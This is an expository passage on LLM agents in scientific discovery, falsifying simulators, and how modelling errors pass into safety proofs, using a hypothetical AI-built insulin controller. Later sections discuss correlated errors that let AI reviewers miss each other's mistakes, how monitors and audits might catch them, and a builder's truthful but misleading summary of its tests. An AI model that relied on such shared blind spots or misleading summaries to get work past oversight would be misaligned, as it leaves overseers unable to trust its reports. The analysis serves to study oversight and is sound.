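The enzyme test comes from *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026). The task is to find a formula that predicts the speed of a reaction from seven inputs, including the temperature, the acidity and the concentration of the *substrate*, the substance the enzyme acts on. Nine worlds use one standard mechanism each, and 48 combine several. MDA starts with nine standard mechanisms and up to 12 suggestions from the language model, so in some worlds it may have the right law from the start.

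The main competitor was the agent from *LLM-AutoSciLab*, which combines a language model with PySR. MDA needed fewer experiments than it did to reach a given accuracy. The comparison excludes 3 of the 57 worlds and about a third of the attempted runs, because Murphy couldn't score the competitor at every budget in those cases.

Murphy prints three of the laws each system had found after 15 experiments. A law passes if its typical error in log(1 + reaction rate) is below 0.05.

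- On a simple law in which the rate levels off as the substrate increases, both systems found the right form.
- On a law that adds an inhibitor and an effect of temperature, MDA passed with an error of 0.033. The competitor's error was 0.750, and its formula raised the temperature to the power of 25.8.
- On a law in which the rate grows as a power of the substrate concentration and never levels off, the competitor passed with an error of 0.018. MDA chose a curve that levels off and failed, with an error of 0.115.

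Even MDA's success on the second law was partial. Its formula multiplied the true law by three factors that don't belong there, one each for a second substrate, the reaction's product and the acidity. Murphy scores MDA's predictions and doesn't require it to recover the true mechanism.

In the diabetes test, MDA must predict how a simulated patient's glucose will respond to new combinations of meals and insulin. Each patient has 13 hidden variables, but MDA receives only noisy glucose readings every five minutes and insulin readings every 15, over six hours. It starts with four simple models and can add variables, up to six in each. MDA is scored on its predictions for twelve unseen combinations for the same patient, after it has seen the first 45 minutes.

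MDA needed fewer experiments than all its competitors, including a version of SINDy that accepts inputs. For one patient, it had built a six-variable model after three experiments, with added variables for recent insulin and the sensor's delay. Such a model can predict well for this patient without matching the simulator's 13 variables.

The neurons test how the agent handles randomness, which the other systems lack. A nerve cell's electrical activity depends on channels that open and close at random, so the same current may trigger a spike one time and not the next. A deterministic model has to predict either a spike or no spike, so if the cell fires half the time, either prediction is wrong by half a spike on average.

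Murphy compared models with and without this randomness, using the same candidate structures and experiments for both. For one neuron, after ten experiments, the normalised error was 0.38 with random dynamics and 7.41 with a deterministic fit. The two versions also estimated parameters and weights differently. But across all six neurons, random dynamics did much better with either way of weighting the models, so the randomness probably accounts for most of the gap.

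It is less clear how much MDA gains from choosing its experiments well. Several competitors received MDA's own data and still did worse, which suggests that much of the advantage comes from having explicit models. But Murphy reports some evidence from the enzyme worlds that MDA's choices beat random ones. In all three tests, researchers had decided in advance which inputs the system could change, and every experiment ran exactly as requested, whereas a real patient might forget to report a meal.

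### How well language models choose for themselves

Many agents let the language model choose the experiment, as in the simulators of SciLaws-Bench. Gandhi and colleagues directly measured how good these choices are. They wrote ten environments as probabilistic programs, on subjects such as the spread of a disease and the choice between money now and more money later. Because they knew each true program, they could calculate the expected information gain of the experiment an agent chose and compare it with that of the best of 100 random experiments.

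Of the six language models tested, GPT-4o came closest to that standard. Another model predicted accurately in some environments despite choosing less informative experiments. Telling the models what the data were about often made their predictions worse. Letting GPT-4o write and fit statistical models didn't reliably help either, because it tended to choose overly simple forms. These results describe models from 2024 and early 2025.

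NewtonBench, the set of altered physical laws mentioned earlier, has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. The agent knows which variables matter, chooses their values and receives the result. An answer is correct if it has the same form as the hidden law, even if its fitted constants differ. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three recent models on NewtonBench, the enzyme worlds and a benchmark called DiscoverPhysics. They compared a plain agent with one that keeps a record of its hypotheses, the evidence for and against each, and open questions. The table gives success rates in percent, first for the plain agent and then for the agent with the record.

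| Model | NewtonBench, all | NewtonBench, hardest group | Enzymes | DiscoverPhysics, within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6 → 60.9 | 3.7 → 11.1 | 64.2 → 79.0 | 0 → 9.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7 → 53.0 | 7.4 → 17.6 | 87.7 → 90.1 | 18.2 → 36.4 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5 → 72.1 | 12.5 → 16.7 | 69.1 → 85.2 | 0 → 9.1 |

The record helped in every case. On the enzyme worlds, a plain agent with Gemini 3.7 Flash already found the exact form of the law 87.7 percent of the time. Murphy didn't test MDA against such an agent, so MDA's lead over the baselines Murphy did use may overstate its advantage.

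Yu and colleagues also examined why agents fail. In 25 percent of the plain agent's NewtonBench runs with the smallest Gemini model, the agent made claims its own data didn't support. It explored too narrowly in 17 percent, and in 16 percent it kept a hypothesis after recognising that the evidence conflicted with it. The record reduced this last error to 9.5 percent but narrow exploration only to 15 percent. Better experiments would therefore solve only part of the problem, because agents also misread their results.

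*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses stranger hidden laws. Its 22 simulated worlds include invisible particles, extra dimensions and forces that change with time. The agent places test particles and observes their noisy paths over several rounds, then submits a program and an explanation. It passes only if the program predicts new paths closely and the explanation satisfies a language-model judge that follows an expert's marking guide.

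Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4 percent of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them at least once in five attempts. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.5 were 21.7 and 36.4 percent, although its predictions were more accurate on average. Wiemann and colleagues then replaced the agents' choices with random starting positions. Both leading models did worse, so their own choices had helped. Open-source models did about as badly with their own choices as with random ones.

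Opus kept improving as the number of rounds rose to 16, while GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving after four. The researchers suspect that GPT-5.5 settles on a law early and then only refines its constants. Even the strongest agents consistently failed on worlds with hidden structure. In one failed run, the agent measured at too few moments to notice that the force changed with time.

Studies from late 2026 include stronger models, but results are still uneven. In one part of *SciGame*, agents had to find altered versions of recently published laws. GPT-6 Astra recovered the exact formula in 9.7 percent of runs with four preset observations and in 16.7 percent when it chose its own experiments. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate fell from 8.3 to 1.4 percent when it chose its own. Astra could run more than four experiments when choosing them itself, so some of its gain may come from having more data.

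With a limit of eight observations, and judged only on accurate predictions, Astra succeeded in 65.3 percent of runs with preset data and 30.6 percent of runs where it chose its own observations. The second figure counts only runs that Astra had solved within eight steps, so the gap looks larger than it would if Astra had been forced to answer at that point.

In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had twelve models explore rooms of simulated balls and boxes without giving them a question to answer. The researchers had altered one physical law in 14 of the 15 rooms. A discovery counted only if it was correct and supported by the model's own experiments. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7 percent of its runs in the altered rooms, and the other eleven models never did. Astra's rate rose to 28.6 percent when the researchers told it that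 it was looking for altered laws and gave it a clue about each room.

One of Astra's experiments separated two rival models. A red ball and a blue ball swapped colours when they collided, and a second collision swapped them back. Two models fit these results: either the balls exchange colours, or each ball flips to the other colour. Another collision between red and blue would have had an information gain of zero, because both models predict the same outcome. Astra instead collided two red balls, which would stay red if balls exchange colours and turn blue if they flip. They stayed red. If the two models were equally probable beforehand, that collision provided one bit of information.

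In another room, Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a ball start moving on its own but continued with the tests it had already planned. An agent must treat an anomaly as worth explaining before it can design an experiment to explain it.

Agents may also improve by reusing lessons from earlier experiments. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn past successes and failures on physics puzzles into short written lessons for later attempts. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on the two hardest puzzles rose from almost zero to 100 and 76 percent. The agent's task in those puzzles is to achieve a result, such as landing a ball on a target, so this is only indirect evidence about finding laws.

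### Rejecting a simulator without a rival

MDA compares candidate models with one another. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) tests a single simulator against records of what people have already done, without a rival model or new experiments. The simulator is a *digital twin*, which predicts how a real process, such as a patient's illness, will respond to different actions.

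Ordinary records can't prove that such a simulator is right. Doctors may give a drug to patients who look worse in ways nobody writes down. Patients who received the drug then differ from those who didn't, so their results don't show what would happen if everyone received it. Statisticians call this *unmeasured confounding*. Cornish and colleagues restate a standard theorem showing that even unlimited records can't remove this ambiguity without further assumptions.

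Records can still prove a simulator wrong. Suppose that 80 percent of a group received a certain dose, that their heart rates averaged 100 an hour later, and that heart rates in this group always lie between 60 and 140. If the other 20 percent had also received the dose, their average would have been between 60 and 140, so the average for the whole group would have been between 92 and 108. A simulator that predicts a whole-group average of 115 is wrong, whatever the doctors' reasons for giving or withholding the dose, but these records can't rule out one that predicts 105.

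In general, let $p$ be the share of patients who received the treatment and $\bar y$ their average outcome. If $Q$ is the average that would result from treating everyone, and outcomes must lie between $y_{\text{lo}}$ and $y_{\text{up}}$, then

$$p\,\bar y+(1-p)\,y_{\text{lo}}\;\le\; Q\;\le\; p\,\bar y+(1-p)\,y_{\text{up}}$$

These bounds, developed by the economist Charles Manski, are narrow only when most patients received the treatment. That is a problem for treatments with several steps. With 25 possible dose combinations each hour, there are 390,625 sequences over four hours, and few patients follow any one of them.

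Cornish and colleagues narrow the bounds by also grouping patients according to what happened during treatment. For example, doctors may usually continue a dose when blood pressure stays low, so a large share of patients with low blood pressure follow the same treatment sequence. When a patient's treatment departs from the sequence, the calculation uses the patient's history only up to that point. They prove that the resulting bounds hold under any amount of confounding and that tightening them requires more assumptions.

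They applied the method to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, using records of 11,677 patients with sepsis from a hospital in Boston. The records covered the first four hours of intensive care, when doctors adjusted fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers used 5 percent of the patients to choose the tests and the rest to run them. They capped unusually high and low values in both the records and the simulations to keep the bounds finite. They ran 1,442 tests on 14 physiological quantities and limited the chance of even one false rejection to 5 percent.

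Pulse failed at least one test on most of the quantities. It failed 24 of 94 tests on blood chloride, 21 of 94 on sodium and 10 of 86 on skin temperature. With Manski's original bounds, it failed far fewer tests, only one of 46 for chloride. Pulse consistently erred low on chloride and skin temperature and high on sodium and glucose. A developer can use this to decide which part of the simulator to repair.

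Comparing the Pulse simulator with the raw records would have been misleading. In one group of patients, Pulse's average bicarbonate level was close to the recorded average, but the test rejected it. In another group, the averages were further apart, but Pulse stayed within the bounds.

A simulator that passes all these tests may still be wrong, since it only has to stay inside the bounds. The method also assumes that future patients will respond as the recorded ones did.

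### Experiments that nobody can run

Some experiments are impossible, and others are too dangerous to run, such as giving a patient an overdose to see which of two models predicts the result. MDA's score doesn't rule out dangerous experiments, because it measures only how much the candidate models disagree, with no penalty for harm. The most informative insulin dose might be one at which a candidate predicts dangerously low glucose. That would harm nobody in Murphy's simulations, but someone would have to exclude such doses before MDA was used on a real patient.

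Excluding forbidden experiments can make it impossible to tell rival models apart. If the spring has a stop at 1.2 but the operator is not allowed to push the weight past 1.1, every permitted experiment has an expected information gain of zero for distinguishing models with the stop from models without it. The modeller has to keep both models, and a safety proof has to hold for both.

Records of past treatment don't fill this gap. If no doctor has ever given a certain dose, $p$ is zero, and the bounds cover the whole range of possible outcomes. This will often happen with dangerous actions, because people avoid them.

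### Assumptions that every candidate shares

Neither model of the tank's outflow includes an effect of temperature, though cold water is more viscous and may pass through a narrow valve more slowly. Each model gives the same prediction for cold water as for warm, so changing the temperature adds nothing to the expected information gain. An agent that chooses experiments by this score has no reason to vary the temperature, even if it has plenty of experiments left. Gandhi and colleagues point out that expected information gain values an experiment correctly only if the assumed model of its results is true.

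MDA's predictive check can expose a shared mistake only if an experiment chosen for another reason happens to reveal it. If all the measurements are at the same temperature, the square root can pass every check and receive nearly all the weight.

Asking a language model for more candidates helps only if the new ones drop the faulty assumption. In one environment designed by Gandhi and colleagues, the task was to find the source of a signal. The language model sometimes assumed that the signal faded evenly around the centre of the map, and kept that assumption as more results came in. Wiemann and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5.5 failed mostly because it never considered the right kind of law.

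An experimenter can set aside a few runs for conditions that the score doesn't recommend, as WorldCoder does with its occasional random actions. Most of these runs will confirm what the models already predict. For the tank, one measurement with cold water would be enough to test the assumption about temperature, if the meter can detect the difference.

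## A glucose model and an insulin controller: how model errors pass into safety evidence

Running cold water through the tank takes a few minutes and harms nobody, but in medicine, an omission in a model may first be discovered in a patient, possibly after a proof based on that model has convinced people that a device is safe. Insulin dosing is a good case study because US regulators already accept some safety evidence from a simulator, and its developers have published its errors as well as its successes.

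### A simulator that replaced animal trials

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to inject it or use a pump. Too little insulin damages the body over years, while too much can cause unconsciousness or death within hours. Researchers have developed the *artificial pancreas*, in which a sensor under the skin measures glucose and an algorithm controls the pump.

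In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agreed that developers could test these algorithms on a simulator instead of on animals, as Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues report in *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (2009). Their team at the universities of Virginia and Padua had built the simulator, now known as the UVA/Padova simulator. In April 2008, the FDA allowed a trial in people solely on the basis of simulated tests.

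The simulator has 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Each is a different set of values for a model with 26 free parameters, so testing an algorithm on them covers more variation between patients than a small animal trial could provide. The simulator also adds the errors of three commercial glucose sensors and the delays of two insulin pumps.

The developers checked that the effect of a unit of insulin varied as much among virtual patients as among real ones. They also used the simulator to reproduce glucose recordings from children in clinical trials and from adults in whom researchers had deliberately induced moderately low glucose. According to Kovatchev and colleagues, an algorithm that fails in the simulator isn't worth testing on people, but one that succeeds still needs a clinical trial.

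One of the three comparisons had covered low glucose, but Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) write in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* that the 2008 model couldn't describe it well. The model left out the stronger effect that insulin has once glucose falls below a certain level. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* adds that the 2008 version underestimated low glucose, so an algorithm could look safer in the simulator than it would be in a patient. By the time the correction appeared, 32 academic research groups had used the simulator.

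The 2013 version added the stronger effect and glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose when it gets too low. It also excluded virtual patients with implausible physiology, which the original random sampling could produce. In a later paper also titled *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018) extended the simulator's range of use from a single meal to a whole day. Users can therefore look up which situations the developers consider the simulator fit for.

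Even the 2008 version included the fact that insulin takes time to work. An injected dose first has to travel from under the skin into the blood. Its action on the body's tissues, $X$, then gradually catches up with the amount in the blood, $I$:

$$\frac{dX}{dt}=-p\,X+p\,(I-I_b)$$

where $I_b$ is the patient's usual insulin level and a smaller $p$ means a longer delay.

### A controller that is safe only in its model

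The following example is hypothetical. Suppose an AI system has to write a simpler patient model from hospital records. In these records, fasting patients received insulin in the evening, and nurses measured their glucose ten hours later. Each unit of insulin had lowered it by 40 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) on average. The AI writes

$$G_{t+1}=G_t-40\,u_t$$

where $G_t$ is the glucose at reading $t$ and $u_t$ is the dose in units. The model assumes that glucose would otherwise stay level overnight. For readings ten hours apart, it is accurate.

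A second AI system then designs a controller that takes a reading every half hour and uses the same equation. The controller aims for 120 mg/dL:

$$u_t=\max\left(0,\;\frac{G_t-120}{40}\right)$$

The specification is that glucose must never fall below 70, the bottom of the target range that Kovatchev and colleagues use. The proof takes two lines. If glucose is at or below 120, the controller gives no insulin and glucose stays the same. If glucose is higher, the dose brings it to exactly 120.

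The proof can also allow for errors in the readings. If a reading is too high by $\varepsilon$, the dose brings glucose to $120-\varepsilon$, so it falls below 70 only if the error exceeds 50. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 9 mg/dL, the chance of an error above 50 is about 1.4 in 100 million per reading. With 16 readings a night, the chance of at least one such error is about two in ten million, and the builder claims a bound of one in a million.

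In the real patient, only a quarter of the remaining insulin acts in each half hour. If $D_t$ is the insulin left over from earlier doses, then

$$G_{t+1}=G_t-10\,(D_t+u_t),\qquad D_{t+1}=0.75\,(D_t+u_t)$$

One unit of insulin still eventually lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL. The table shows a night that starts at 200 mg/dL, with no errors in the readings. The third column gives what the AI's model predicted half an hour earlier.

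| Minutes | Real glucose | Predicted glucose | Dose | Earlier insulin still to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | – | 2 | 0 |
| 30 | 180 | 120 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 150 | 120 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 90 | 120 | 120 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 120 | 98 | 120 | 0 | 1.69 |
| 150 | 81 | 98 | 0 | 1.27 |
| 180 | 68 | 81 | 0 | 0.95 |

Two units would have been enough. But after half an hour most of the first dose hasn't acted yet, so the controller keeps giving more. By 90 minutes the patient has received 4.25 units, and the reading is exactly on target. Glucose falls below 70 about an hour and a half later and would eventually reach 30, which is life-threatening. A real patient's glucagon might slow the fall, but Dalla Man and colleagues note that this defence weakens over years of diabetes.

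### How the mistake comes to look verified

The AI's model passes most of the checks described in earlier sections. After ten hours only 0.3 percent of a dose remains, so two units have lowered glucose by 79.7 mg/dL, close to the model's prediction of 80. Neither a replay check on the hospital records nor a test on held-out patients from the same hospital finds an error. The equation's units are consistent, and in the model more insulin lowers glucose while no insulin leaves it unchanged. A proof checker accepts the proof because every step follows from the equation.

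None of these checks compares the model with a patient half an hour after a dose. The records supported a claim about readings ten hours apart, but the model applied it to any interval, and the proof turned it into a probability. If the summary given to a hospital says only that mathematicians have verified the controller to one in a million, a reader cannot tell that the model omits the delay.

*Error laundering* happens when an unnoticed mistake in a model comes to look verified because someone derived a formal result from that model. It can happen without dishonesty, as in the example, where the proof is valid and the held-out test really took place. The proof provides no evidence about how quickly insulin works, but it can still make people more confident in a model that gets that speed wrong.

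### Adding the probability that the model is wrong

A safety claim should therefore include the probability that the model doesn't apply. Let $H$ be the event that the patient comes to harm and $V$ the event that the model is valid, meaning that the proved bound holds for the real patient. Then

$$P(H)=P(H\mid V)\,P(V)+P(H\mid \text{not }V)\,P(\text{not }V)$$

The proof shows that $P(H\mid V)$ is at most $e$. Let $d$ be the probability that the model is not valid. Since $P(V)$ and $P(H\mid\text{not }V)$ can't exceed 1,

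$$P(H)\le e+d$$

If $e$ is 0.000001 and $d$ is 0.01, the bound is 0.010001, or about one in a hundred. A stronger proof that lowered $e$ to one in a billion would change only the sixth decimal place of the bound, while halving $d$ would almost halve it.

The true risk may be lower, because an invalid model doesn't always lead to harm. The hypothetical controller brings glucose below 70 mg/dL only on nights when it starts above about 164 mg/dL. But the proof doesn't cover cases where the model is wrong, so a cautious reader has to assume that all of them lead to harm.

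The two parts of the bound also describe different kinds of risk. Suppose a million people use the controller for one night. If the model is valid, at most about one should have dangerously low glucose because of a bad reading. If the model leaves out the delay, the same error applies to all million people at once. A value of 0.01 for $d$ therefore means a 1 percent chance of a mass failure, which is much worse for a health service than the same expected number of unrelated accidents.

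A proof can't establish $d$, but an assessor could estimate it by checking many models that the same AI system had written for similar purposes. To be 95 percent confident that at most 1 percent of such models are invalid, the assessor would have to check about 300 against reality and find no failures. Showing with the same confidence that $d$ is below one in a million would take about three million models. Nobody has such a collection, so in practice assessors have to judge $d$, and it will usually make up most of the total.

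### Two builders who make the same mistake

An obvious way to reduce $d$ is to have two AI systems build the model separately and accept it only if they agree. If each builder errs with probability $p$, and the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the probability that both err is

$$p^2+\rho\,p\,(1-p)$$

If each builder has a 10 percent chance of making a mistake ($p=0.1$) and their errors are independent ($\rho=0$), the chance that both make one is 1 percent. With a correlation of 0.5, it is $0.01+0.5\times0.09=0.055$, or 5.5 percent. In that case, once the first builder has made a mistake, the second has a 55 percent chance of making one too.

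Suppose that whenever both builders are wrong, they make the same mistake and so agree. Both are right 85.5 percent of the time and both are wrong 5.5 percent of the time, so 6 percent of the models they agree on are wrong. With one builder, 10 percent of models would be wrong. With two independent builders, 1.2 percent of the models they agree on would be wrong. The second builder helps, but much less than users might expect.

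Several groups have measured how often language models make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

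The errors of newer models also overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90 percent of the time on one set of 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. To express what this costs, Hossain and colleagues calculate how many independent judges would give an equally precise average:

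$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ the average correlation between their errors. For these three judges the answer is 1.4. For a panel of ten based on smaller open models, it is 3.5.

Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which would make good judges appear wrong on the same questions. Randomly changing up to 10 percent of the answers in the key barely affected the correlation for the ten-judge panel, but judges that rarely err could be more sensitive to errors in the key. Mixing strong and weak models made the errors more independent but didn't always make the verdicts better. The three leading models voting alone were right 93.3 percent of the time, compared with 91.5 percent for a mixed panel of eleven.

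Experiments on writing programs are closer to the insulin example than experiments on judging answers, because the insulin example involves writing a model. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a well-known experiment from 1986. In the original, 27 people each wrote a program to decide whether to authorise a missile launch, and the programs often failed on the same inputs. In the repeat, AI agents wrote the programs in three programming languages, and 48 programs passed an initial set of 200 tests. When these were run on a million further inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about 115 times.

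Many of the programs contained the same geometric mistake. They had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points lie almost in a line, the circle through all three is much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle through them has a radius of about 5. Changing the programming language or the agent didn't remove the mistake.

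Redundancy still improved reliability. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44 percent of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one language model, voting achieved less than 30 percent of the possible improvement.

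### When the checker resembles the builder

Shared errors also weaken checks in which one AI system reviews another's work. If the builder leaves out the insulin delay and the reviewer would have left it out too, the reviewer will not catch the omission. Kim and colleagues measured this effect by using one model's answers to mark another's. Judges gave less accurate models higher scores than they deserved, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. Scores were inflated most for models from the judge's own company or family. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that judges favour models similar to themselves.

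SciLaws-Bench has this weakness, since GPT-5.4-mini was both the judge and one of the models under test. Replacing it with a different kind of AI system might not fix this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two models built for making decisions and found that their errors were also correlated.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) describes the wider problem of deciding which AI-generated programs and theories are right. This has become the main difficulty because AI systems have made proposing them very easy. If one family of models both generates and evaluates the proposals, a rising score may show only that the models' outputs agree with each other. A measurement of a patient's glucose avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on any language model's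 assumptions about insulin.

Reviewers also need to know exactly what the builder tested, so they should rerun its tests instead of relying on its summary. Even an accurate summary can mislead. For example, the hypothetical builder could truthfully report that its insulin model had passed a test on held-out patients.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

The insulin example bears on a dispute about the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues to use a world model to prove AI systems safe. Critics regard the model as the weak point. They complain that supporters point to simple, well-understood systems when asked whether the approach is feasible, and to the dangers of very capable AI when asked why it matters. They doubt, for example, that anyone could write a model of human psychology that includes every way an AI system might manipulate a person. A model vague enough to be certainly true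 might allow almost anything, which would make it useless for proving safety. Critics mostly welcome plans to monitor a system in use, but say a real guarantee wouldn't need monitoring.

Defenders agree that no model is perfect, but they reply that a model can leave out a great deal and still support a correct proof, as long as what really happens is among the possibilities it allows. For example, some propose screening artificial DNA by predicting whether any protein it encodes could help a virus enter human cells. This would block some useful gene therapies, but a developer may accept false alarms to miss fewer real threats. Defenders also say that people can audit an explicit model, that a monitor can switch to a backup when reality departs from the model, and that a proof covering only the next few steps is easier to trust. They argue that other approaches to AI safety also depend on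 assumptions, which are usually unwritten.

Most defenders limit the claim to fields with well-established science, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and don't expect to prove that a chatbot is safe. Insulin dosing is the kind of problem they have in mind, so it is a fair test of their proposed safeguards.

### Trying the safeguards on the insulin controller

An audit would probably catch this mistake, because a diabetes specialist who saw $G_{t+1}=G_t-40u_t$ next to the words "every half hour" would ask where the delay was. Nobody could find the same mistake by reading a neural network's weights, which supports the defenders' argument. But this model is only one line long. The UVA/Padova simulator is much larger, and although specialists built it, they didn't correct its behaviour at low glucose until 2013.

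Making the model conservative helps only if the modeller is uncertain about the part that is wrong. Suppose the verifier allows each unit of insulin to lower glucose by anything from 30 to 50 mg/dL. Starting from 200, the lowest possible level is 100, so the controller passes. If the range extends to 80, the verifier rejects the controller, and its designers might halve every dose to get it through. In the real patient, the new controller takes glucose from 200 to 72, which is just within the limit, but from 220 to 60, which is below it.

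A model that is uncertain about timing does much better. Suppose it allows insulin from the past six hours to act at any moment. A safe controller then has to subtract all of that insulin from the next dose:

$$u_t=\max\left(0,\;\frac{G_t-120}{40}-\text{insulin given in the past six hours}\right)$$

The controller gives two units at the start and nothing half an hour later, and the patient's glucose settles at 120. This proof assumes that insulin has finished acting after six hours. In the example, about 3 percent remains, so the error is much smaller. However, the modeller has to suspect that timing matters before adding the uncertainty.

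Monitoring can also save this patient. After half an hour the model predicts 120 and the reading is 180, a difference far too large to be sensor error. If the monitor stops the pump at that point, the first dose lowers glucose only to 120.

A designer worried about low glucose might instead set the alarm to respond only when readings are lower than predicted. On this night, readings fall below the prediction by at most about 22 mg/dL. Sensor error alone can easily make two successive readings differ by 13 mg/dL, and an alarm set at three times that amount, about 39 mg/dL, would never sound. An alarm set to sound when glucose reaches 70 mg/dL would do so after three hours. By then the controller would already have stopped giving insulin, but the insulin remaining in the body would lower glucose by another 38 mg/dL. Switching off the pump would change nothing, so the backup would have to give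 the patient sugar.

Independent builders are likely to miss the delay if they receive the same records. Two AI systems that see only readings ten hours apart have little reason to include a delay, so their agreement wouldn't be evidence about the first half hour. Different data would probably help more than a different language model. When Murphy's system received glucose readings every five minutes, it added variables for recent insulin to one patient's model. The developers could also run the controller on the UVA/Padova simulator, which includes the delay and which human experts built from other data.

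Sealed data, which someone else holds until the model is final, prevent a builder from adjusting the model to fit the test, but they don't make the test relevant. Sealed records from the same hospital would again contain readings ten hours apart, and the model would pass. One sealed recording with a reading half an hour after a dose would be enough to reject the model. Whoever chooses the sealed data therefore needs to know how the controller will be used, including how often it can repeat a dose.

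Some reviewers might require a source for every term in the model, much as INDRA stores the source of every Statement. The hypothetical model would satisfy this rule because the hospital records support the figure of 40, but the rule would not catch a missing term, which has no entry to check. A stricter rule would require the builder to list the known effects of insulin and justify each omission. The list would include delayed action, since the equations of the 2008 simulator contain it.

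The list could include only effects that someone had already described. A list written in 2008 might have omitted the stronger effect of insulin at low glucose, because Dalla Man and colleagues relied partly on later studies when they added it to the model. To find effects that nobody has described, researchers have to observe patients using the controller, starting with a few under close supervision and with sugar at hand.
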